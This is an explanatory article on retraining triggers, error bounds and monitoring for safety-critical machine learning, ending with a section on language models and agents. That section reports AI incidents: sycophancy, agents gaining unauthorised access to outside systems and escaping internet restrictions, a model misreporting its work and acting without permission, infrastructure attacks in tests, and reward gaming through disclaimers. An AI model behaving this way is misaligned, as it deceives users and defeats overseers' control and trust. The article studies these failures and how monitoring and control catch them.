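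1. During initial development, engineers list the assumptions in the safety case and build monitors for them. If a speech recogniser has learned only from adult voices, for instance, a monitor should detect other voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it.
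3. If retraining is necessary, engineers choose a method that limits the changes to the model, repeat the affected parts of the assessment and update the monitors.

Transfer learning keeps some layers of a neural network fixed and retrains the others. This can reduce the work on data and training, but it reduces the work of testing less. Even if only the last layer changes, any prediction can change, because every prediction passes through that layer. Evidence about the fixed layers therefore cannot replace tests of the whole network.

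Picardi and colleagues present transfer assurance as a concept and say they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally. They also found no guidance on when to gather more data, relabel existing data or restrict the system's use. Until methods for partial reassessment exist, full reassessment is the safer default for a safety-critical model.

### How regulators treat planned retraining

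Regulators face the same problem, since an approval applies to the system they examined. One solution is to approve a procedure for future changes together with the original system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices make the changes described in an authorised predetermined change control plan without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, a plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates.

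The protocol is also where manufacturers define what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drop in performance. The FDA does not prescribe one threshold for all devices, so manufacturers must justify their own. If a new version fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer cannot use the plan to release it.

A similar plan for the vehicle could allow engineers to refit the drift model with new data from the same track when the error bound reaches 0.08 m/s. They could release the new model only if it passed the five steps above. A higher gain or a different track would be outside the plan and need new approval.

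The EU AI Act takes a comparable approach to high-risk AI systems. Providers must assess a system before selling it, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. An unplanned change counts if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

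The Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must collect and analyse data on the performance of high-risk systems throughout the systems' lifetime. This data can show when retraining is necessary, but the Act sets no numerical limit on model error and lets the provider choose what triggers retraining.

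Aviation guidance has been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that finish training before approval and then stay fixed, so it would not cover a vehicle that adds a data point every 0.4 metres. Engineers can still train a new version on the ground, but they need to show again that it meets the requirements. He and Schumann list objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance, including measurable guarantees for new inputs and an evaluation on test data.

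The design by He and Schumann allows some adaptation without learning in flight. A separately certified monitor checks which of two networks is active and can switch to the other if it better suits the current conditions. If neither meets the requirements, the monitor activates a fallback. Because both networks remain fixed, engineers can test them and the switching rules beforehand, but the system cannot adapt to a condition that neither has learned to handle.

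## When error outside the training data cannot be bounded in advance

The rule so far relies on an error bound that holds beyond the measurements. An engineer can often justify such a bound for a vehicle on a short track. For a system that works from camera images, it may be impossible to say how quickly the error can grow with distance from the data.

### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose the vehicle has measured a drift of 0.3 m/s along the first 10 metres of track and has never gone further. Beyond that point, the true drift might stay at 0.3 m/s, or it might climb to 1.1 m/s at 12 metres. Both drifts produce the same measurements, so any learning method returns the same model, standard deviation and error bound for both.

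If the model predicts 0.3 m/s at 12 metres, its error there is zero for the constant drift and 0.8 m/s for the rising one. A prediction of 0.7 m/s would be off by 0.4 m/s in either case, but the error would be larger if the drift rose more steeply. For any error bound the method returns, some drift that fits all the data would produce a larger error, even if more measurements were taken over the first 10 metres.

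Until the vehicle takes a reading beyond 10 metres, a trigger that uses only the existing data also behaves identically for both drifts, so it either gives a false alarm on the constant drift or misses the rising one.

The earlier bounds avoid this problem by ruling out some possibilities in advance. If the model error changes by at most 0.2 m/s per metre, it is at most 0.02 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.42 m/s at 12 metres, which rules out the rising drift. The parameter set relies on an assumed formula, the Gaussian process on a kernel and a limit on the function's norm, and the distance-aware network on its Lipschitz constants. Conformal calibration allows for the rising drift but relies on future errors being exchangeable with past ones, which fails once the vehicle reaches new track. Measurements from the first 10 metres cannot show whether any of these assumptions holds further on.

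### Training in one setting and working in another

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version of this argument for classifiers. Their learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution, where it will have to work. It therefore knows more than the vehicle did, because it can see which new inputs will occur. They examine three assumptions:

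- Covariate shift means that the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in both distributions.
- The inputs are similar if the source and target give nearly the same probability to every region where two of the available classifiers could disagree.
- A good joint classifier exists if one of the available classifiers has a low error on both distributions.

Similar inputs and a good joint classifier are together enough to bound the target error. An earlier result shows that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, the joint classifier's two error rates, and the distance between the source and target inputs. If the source error is 3 percent, the joint classifier's error rates total 2 percent, and the distance is 5 percent, the target error is at most 10 percent.

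Covariate shift cannot replace either of these assumptions. If it holds with only one of them, then for every learner and every sample size there is a labelling of the target on which the learner has at least a 50 percent chance of having an error rate of 50 percent or more. The theorem for dissimilar inputs applies to classes of classifiers that include something like a movable boundary on a line. The theorem for a missing joint classifier applies to any class with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), provided there are infinitely many possible inputs.

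The proofs place the source and target inputs at alternating points on a line, so close together that the two distributions look alike. Since no point belongs to both, the covariate shift assumption does not restrict the target labels. They could all be 1 or all be 0, and the learner's error rates in these two cases add up to 100 percent.

Engineers can use unlabelled data to estimate how similar the training and target inputs are. But they cannot check whether a single classifier could be accurate on both the training and target data without target labels, so they have to assume that one exists.

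Reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs can increase the error. A pair of examples by Ben-David and colleagues, adapted here to a 1-kilometre track, shows how. A classifier places a single boundary and labels everything before it "windy" and everything after it "calm". In the training data, the first 700 metres and the last 100 metres are windy, and the rest is calm. The best boundary is at 700 metres, which is wrong only on the last 100 metres. If the vehicle will now work only on those last 100 metres, reweighting moves the boundary to the end of the track. This cuts the error from 100 percent to zero if the stretch is still windy, but raises it from zero to 100 percent if the wind has dropped, and the available data are the same in both cases.

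Ben-David and Urner later showed, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions, the required number of examples grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

### Estimating the error without seeing outcomes

A retraining trigger only requires an estimate of the old model's error under the new conditions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, show that estimating this error is in general as hard as finding a good predictor for those conditions. They assume complete knowledge of the source distribution, including labels, and of the target inputs. Even then, if the classifier can be any function, its target accuracy can be determined only if the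 assumptions about the change leave exactly one possibility for how labels depend on inputs in the target.

Suppose a classifier calls the ground slippery whenever a sensor reads "dark". In the training data, half of the ground is slippery. The sensor reads "dark" on 90 percent of slippery ground and 30 percent of firm ground, so the classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time. In operation, the share of dark readings rises from 60 to 84 percent. There are two common explanations:

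- Under covariate shift, a dark reading means slippery ground as often as before. The classifier is then wrong on 25 percent of dark and 12.5 percent of light readings, which gives an error rate of 23 percent.
- Under label shift, the sensor responds to each kind of ground as before, but slippery ground has become more common. Its share must be 90 percent to explain the readings, and the error rate is 12 percent.

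With a tolerance of 15 percent, the operator should retrain in the first case but not in the second. The operator cannot tell which case applies from the readings alone. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change. Here, a few outcomes from the new conditions would show which case applies.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 8 percent of validation cases, the threshold is set so that 8 percent of them fall below it. If 15 percent of new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 15 percent. On a range of image and language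 benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some changes in the data, which follows from their theorem. It would, for instance, underestimate the error of a model that becomes less accurate without becoming less confident.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system could also hand control to its fallback whenever a detector flags an input as out-of-distribution, without estimating the error. The detector has to learn to recognize such inputs from in-distribution examples alone.

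Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, examine when this is possible. They call detection learnable if one algorithm comes as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation under consideration. They find that:

- If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, including overlapping ones, detection is not learnable for any class containing at least two different detectors.
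- If the two kinds of input never overlap, detection is still not learnable when the class has a finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by at least one detector in the class, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.
- For fully connected neural networks and non-overlapping inputs, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
- If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal for the familiar inputs and for every possible kind of unfamiliar input at once.

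Digital images technically satisfy the finite-input condition. But even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so this kind of learnability may require more data than anyone could collect.

The 2022 paper also conjectured that detection is learnable whenever the class contains a perfect detector and has a finite VC dimension. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves this with a class whose VC dimension is only 1. Each detector in the class accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a finite sample leaves infinitely many candidates for that number.

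They also prove that if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When α is 10 percent, this limit is 9 percent, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than the 10 percent error of accepting every input.

Further assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? | Can the designer calculate the required sample size beforehand? |
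|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Only with a known maximum size of the familiar region |
| Known limit on how abruptly the probability density of either kind of input changes | Yes | Only with a known maximum size of the familiar region |
| Familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not with two or more input variables | – |
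| Familiar region is convex and its inputs have a probability density | Yes | Not with two or more input variables, even if the region's maximum size is known |

The second row gives a simple detector. If every unfamiliar position is more than 0.5 metres from every familiar one, the vehicle can accept all positions within 0.5 metres of a training example without ever accepting an unfamiliar one. It may still reject familiar positions until it has enough examples, and nobody can say how many are enough without knowing the length of the familiar track.

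The minimum distance plays the same part as the Lipschitz constant did for error bounds. Data from familiar places cannot confirm it.

### Whether no bound exists or none is known

These worst-case theorems show that each method fails in some situation, but not how often such situations arise. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties.

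The theorems also do not show that the error is unlimited. The drift between 10 and 12 metres has a maximum today, so the model error there is bounded. A surveyor could measure that maximum, but nobody can calculate it from readings taken on the first 10 metres. When a bound exists but is unknown, the engineer should look for a different kind of information, such as a survey, a design standard or a few readings from the new stretch, rather than waste effort collecting more of the same data.

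Sometimes the only bound that holds is too loose to be useful. For example, a classifier's error rate can never exceed 100 percent, but that does not help an operator who can tolerate only 5 percent. If someone can tamper with the track after the survey, there may be no useful bound. The retraining rule can then correct the model after an error but cannot guarantee a warning beforehand.

### The number of tests needed for rare failures

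An operator who cannot bound the error might rely on a long record without failures. Suppose a vehicle completes 3,000 independent trips without a failure. If the probability of failure per trip were p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent.

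For n trips without failure, the limit is about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trips. Trips in the runway simulations by He and Schumann last three minutes each, so running 3 million of them one after another would take 17 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips.

The test trips must also represent future conditions. Suppose the vehicle fails on half of its trips in storms and never otherwise, and storms affect one trip in 10,000. The vehicle then has an 86 percent chance of completing 3,000 trips without failure. If the operator moves it to a place where one trip in ten is stormy, the failure rate becomes 5 percent, 50 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Even three million trips in the old place would give a limit that applies only to the old mix of weather.

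Retraining creates a similar problem because the new model has no track record. An operator who retrains every week and relies on testing alone would need 3 million new trips each time to keep showing a failure rate below one in a million. Frequent retraining keeps the model up to date but prevents the operator from accumulating evidence about rare failures.

### Restricting where the system operates

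Engineers can limit the system to an operating domain, a set of conditions in which they have checked it. The vehicle's domain might be the first 10 metres of track with wind below 5 m/s. The retraining rule keeps its full guarantee inside the domain if the error bound is valid there. Only the fallback's guarantee holds outside the domain.

The vehicle must therefore react before it leaves the domain. Braking from 1.5 m/s at 1 m/s², it needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it must start braking by 8.87 metres along the track. It cannot anticipate a gust in the same way, so the error bound must also hold at wind speeds somewhat above 5 m/s, for long enough to let the fallback take over.

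Retraining can enlarge the domain. The vehicle collects data beyond 10 metres while running its fallback controller, and the engineers move the boundary after the new model passes its acceptance test.

This approach works well when a few measured quantities describe the domain. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible to validate the whole operating domain of systems that interpret camera images, because the inputs have too many dimensions. A domain such as "city streets in daylight" can contain an overturned truck, pedestrians in winter clothes that the model never saw in training, or a dog when the model has no category for dogs.

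A model can misclassify even images from the distribution it was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 91 percent for the best model on ImageNet, a standard image collection, so it gets nearly one image in ten wrong. In such a domain, the retraining rule supports at most a statistical claim about the failure rate, and the number of tests limits how strong that claim can be.

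### Limits that hold whatever the model predicts

Some safety requirements can be checked without the learned model, so no error in the model, however large, affects the check. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle and intervenes if the robot comes too close.

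The retraining rule then affects only performance. If a trigger fires too late, the robot might stop more often than necessary, but it should not hit anyone. The safety guarantee depends on the brakes and the laser, which engineers can test separately, and on the robot being able to stop safely anywhere.

However, many requirements are hard to express in terms of raw sensor readings. A drone making an emergency landing in a city must find a place without people, and Ferreira and colleagues note that only neural networks can reliably provide this information from camera images. They warn that rules based on raw sensor data can be too conservative or even unusable. A drone that avoided every object its laser detected might have nowhere to land. For these requirements, safety still depends on the learned model and therefore on an error bound.

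### Monitoring the safety requirement itself

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) predict whether the system is about to violate a safety requirement, regardless of whether its inputs are familiar. They motivate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the gravity or the pole's length or mass, the motion often became very unlike the training data, but in many of these cases the controller still kept the pole upright, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have fired unnecessarily.

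They tested their monitor on two simulated cars. At every time step, it

1. predicts the car's next five states from its last five,
2. calculates the predicted safety margin, which is the smallest distance to an obstacle over those five steps minus the required distance,
3. raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance based on recent prediction errors,
4. compares an earlier prediction with what has since happened and adjusts the allowance,
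5. saves the case for retraining if the prediction error was above a threshold.

For example, the first car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. If its smallest predicted distance is 0.45 metres, the margin is 0.15 metres. An allowance of 0.20 metres exceeds that margin and triggers an alarm.

The allowance comes from adaptive conformal inference with a target miss rate of 10 percent. A miss occurs when the true margin is smaller than the predicted margin minus the allowance. The algorithm sets the allowance using a working miss rate, which it lowers by 0.45 percentage points after each miss and raises by 0.05 points after each success. One miss therefore balances nine successes, whatever the inputs.

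With these settings, the average probability of a miss over T steps is at most 0.1 + 21/T. The first car's runs last at most 200 steps, and the bound for a run of that length is 20.5 percent. The bound takes 2,100 steps to come within one percentage point of the 10 percent target. Lin and colleagues also observed sudden drops in the success rate at difficult places such as sharp corners.

Large prediction errors trigger retraining of the monitor's predictor, while the car's controller stays the same. For the first car, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the errors under normal conditions. The algorithm trains additional predictors on groups of similar saved cases, then uses whichever predictor best matches the current situation. Keeping the old predictors preserves the monitor's accuracy in familiar conditions.

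The first car drove through hallways with a faulty laser sensor, and the second raced against up to five other cars after training with only one. In the following results, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and the warning time is at most five steps:

| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
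| Five laser rays missing | Prediction without allowance | 48% | 100% | 2.9 steps |
| | With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 steps |
| | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 steps |
| Strong laser noise | Prediction without allowance | 79% | 97% | 4.0 steps |
| | With adaptive allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 steps |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 79% | 4.9 steps |
| Up to five other cars | Prediction without allowance | 82% | 71% | 4.2 steps |
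| | With adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 steps |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 steps |

With missing laser rays, the adaptive allowance satisfied its formal guarantee but missed 44 percent of the violations. This is possible because the guarantee counts all time steps equally, and most steps are harmless. Retraining provided most of the improvement here, although no theorem guarantees that it will. With five other cars, about four in ten alarms were false even after retraining.

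Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. The faulty laser therefore affected only the controller, whereas on a real car it could cause errors in the monitor too. The study measures the quality of the alarms, so it does not show whether a fallback could have avoided the collisions within five steps.

Under these assumptions, the retraining rule can guarantee a long-run rate of correct margin predictions in unfamiliar conditions, but not a warning before any particular collision.

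### Detecting harm quickly and accepting some of it

If individual failures are minor, an operator can let them happen and limit their number. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day and scrapes one bumper a day on average, and the operator stops the fleet after eight scrapes in one day. If scrapes occur independently, this rule causes a false alarm about once every 270 years. If a change in conditions raises the scrape rate to 5 percent of trips, the eighth scrape comes after about four hours.

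Delays in reporting can matter more than the threshold. If reports arrive a day late, the fleet has about 50 more scrapes before it stops, for a total of 58.

The operator can limit the damage without bounding the model error by limiting the number of trips exposed to it. Even if every trip suddenly began to fail, at most 1,000 trips could take place during the one-day delay, so the total would be about 1,008 scrapes. Releasing a retrained model to a tenth of the fleet first would reduce this to about 108.

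A retraining rule can guarantee a limit on the total harm from a sudden change before the operator responds, provided there is a maximum harm per failure, a maximum reporting delay and a way to stop the system safely. A slow change can cause a few extra failures every day without setting off the alarm, so the operator also needs a test that adds up evidence over longer periods. The rule is unsuitable if even a single failure is unacceptable, because it is triggered only after at least one failure.

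## Applying the rule to language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running code or using websites. On the vehicle, the learned model predicted the drift and a separate controller set the speed. A language model selects its own outputs, so there is usually no separate controller whose tolerance engineers could calculate, and retraining the model also changes how it selects outputs.

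### What counts as an error and who measures it

The closest equivalent of the vehicle's model error is how badly a language model predicts text. Developers often report it as perplexity,

exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind choice among four words. This error is easy to measure on any text but is a poor guide to safety, because a model that predicts text well can still deceive its user.

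For safety purposes, a language model's error is the difference between what it does and what it should do. Because this difference can't be calculated by subtracting one number from another, a person or another model has to judge each answer, and that judge may share the model's faults.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests on prepared questions generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

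Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial also relied partly on such ratings. Users who like being agreed with would rate agreement highly in both. An engineer would make the same mistake by checking a new drift model against the miscalibrated sensor that supplied its training data.

OpenAI completed the release of its GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had no numerical bound on sycophancy that could have stopped the release, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

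Some agent errors are matters of fact, such as whether an agent entered a computer system without permission, but they can be hard to find. During security tests, several Claude models from the developer Anthropic gained access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged record and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar severity. Its original search of about 141,000 records had found only three because it did not include the set that contained the fourth.

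### Tolerance without an equation

The vehicle's tolerance of 0.10 m/s followed from its gain and its 0.05 m limit. No comparable equation converts, say, a 2 percent rate of deceptive answers into an amount of harm, so developers use substitutes.

Anthropic rates some risks in words, and an engineer cannot check a measured error rate against such a rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August 2026 risk report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

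OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, when it cancelled the new model's release in September 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

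This trigger fired before the release, as it should. But Jain described a decline from the previous model and gave no absolute limit. A test that only compares each model with the previous one can let errors accumulate. If a developer allowed the rate of deceptive answers to rise by 5 percent with each version, it could rise by 63 percent over ten versions without any version failing the test.

The closest equivalent to a tolerance is a test that a model must pass before anyone may use it. OpenAI introduced an alignment test of this kind that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before internal use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a test in which a model is given very hard security tasks and could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

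A score of zero does not rule out failures. By the earlier limit of about 3/n, zero attempts in 300 independent tests is compatible with up to about 10,000 attempts across a million similar tasks.

### Capability thresholds

The thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks usually concern what a model can do, whereas an error bound concerns how far its behaviour departs from what it should be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that these frameworks also set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate.

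OpenAI's framework rates a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra met this threshold, and in the same document called it the company's most aligned model to date. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold while its error rate falls. Conversely, GPT-4o's sycophancy was a large error that involved no dangerous new skill.

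When an AI system crosses a capability threshold, the same error can do more harm, so the tolerance has to fall or the safeguards have to improve. Similarly, a faster motor would lengthen the rover's braking distance even if its model were no worse.

In December 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under this proposal, a smaller prediction error would bring a model closer to the limit, whereas on the vehicle it gives the controller more freedom.

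OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. The company suggests criteria for crossing the first limit that focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and it finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Such criteria would at least test whether someone can measure the error, which is the first of the rule's five requirements.

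A developer can also withdraw a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

### Whether the warning comes before the harm

The vehicle's uncertainty trigger fires as the error bound approaches the tolerance, whereas most triggers at AI developers have fired after something went wrong.

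In August 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. The company's agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It paused training of its most capable models again in September after an agent reached a public chatbot despite the company's internet restrictions. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

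Anthropic's trigger fired much later. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to the company that an April 2026 incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused external security evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training tasks.

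OpenAI came closest to the full cycle with a model for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed failures that existing tests had missed. Restricting the model to a few people had limited the damage. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

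| Case | What fired the trigger | Numerical error bound | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and internal signals after release | None | Return to the previous version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Signs of cheating during training | None reported | Three days of training undone |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | Failures during internal use | None reported | Access paused, new tests and further training |
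| OpenAI's two-week pause, August 2026 | Hugging Face incident and a possible Critical capability | None reported, only a capability threshold | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Unauthorised access found in old records | None reported | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | An agent's access to a public chatbot | None reported | Training and evaluation paused |
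| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse test results than its predecessor | None reported | Release cancelled |

The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra came from training or tests, before release. The agent that led to OpenAI's second pause was also still in training, but it had already reached an outside service. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was independent of any safety incidents.

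Once a monitor detects a possible problem, the speed of the response depends mostly on people. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent that acts every 10 seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. By November, OpenAI could stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same agent could take only three or four actions in that time, so nearly all the delay comes from detection and judgement.

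Anthropic's new classifier avoids this delay by checking an attempted action before it takes effect, although it can only stop actions it detects. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate set designed to review the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

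Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real. This is the problem of error outside the training data, and here nobody can list the relevant conditions in advance.

### What the fallback can be

A chatbot's developer can return to an older model. This worked for GPT-4o because the previous version had a record of use and had less of the new fault. An older model is a weaker fallback than a verified controller, since a good record doesn't show how the model will behave in new situations.

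A developer can safely stop a training run, but stopping an agent in the middle of a task is riskier. If the agent stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database, both databases may be unusable. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task for Astra, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before the agent continues, but tasks that run through other companies' software stop.

Isolation is a limit that holds whatever the model does, like the industrial robot's brakes and laser. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Protection then depends on the isolation, which engineers can test separately. Isolation offers much less protection once the model is in use, because customers want agents that can reach their email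 and code.

Any fallback also has to be switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that come close to a written version of the rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

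1. The training team argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team responds.
3. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
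5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, plans for pausing all affected runs take effect.

The fifth step applies the logic of the error bound but sets no number. An engineer who learns that the vehicle's Lipschitz constant is wrong should stop relying on the bound, even if no error has appeared. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also recommend thresholds that block a run when a model too often recognises that it is being tested. Such a threshold protects the measured error rate, which is misleading if the model behaves differently in tests.

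OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, so OpenAI's version leaves out the stage engineers usually write them for. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

thezvi objects that a list of known risks does not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and that an attempt at a harmful action should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The second suggestion would make the trigger much faster. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, counting the attempts gives a hundred times as much data as counting the failures.

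### Whether retraining reduces the error

In a Gaussian process, the length scale keeps the effect of a new reading local. Nobody knows a comparable measure of distance between a language model's tasks, so it is hard to predict what else a correction will change.

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic included a reward for honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10 percent of the tasks. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use longer.

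Some evidence suggests that targeted retraining works. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had Claude devise training methods against ten known alignment failures, and the methods mitigated them. The researchers rejected any method that damaged one of a limited set of other abilities chosen beforehand. Anthropic notes that the failures were narrower than those in real products, that the tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

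The unmeasured abilities could matter a great deal. Suppose a correction has a 1 percent chance of damaging each of 200 abilities, independently, and the developer tests 20 of them. Even if all 20 are intact, there is an 84 percent chance that the correction damaged at least one of the other 180.

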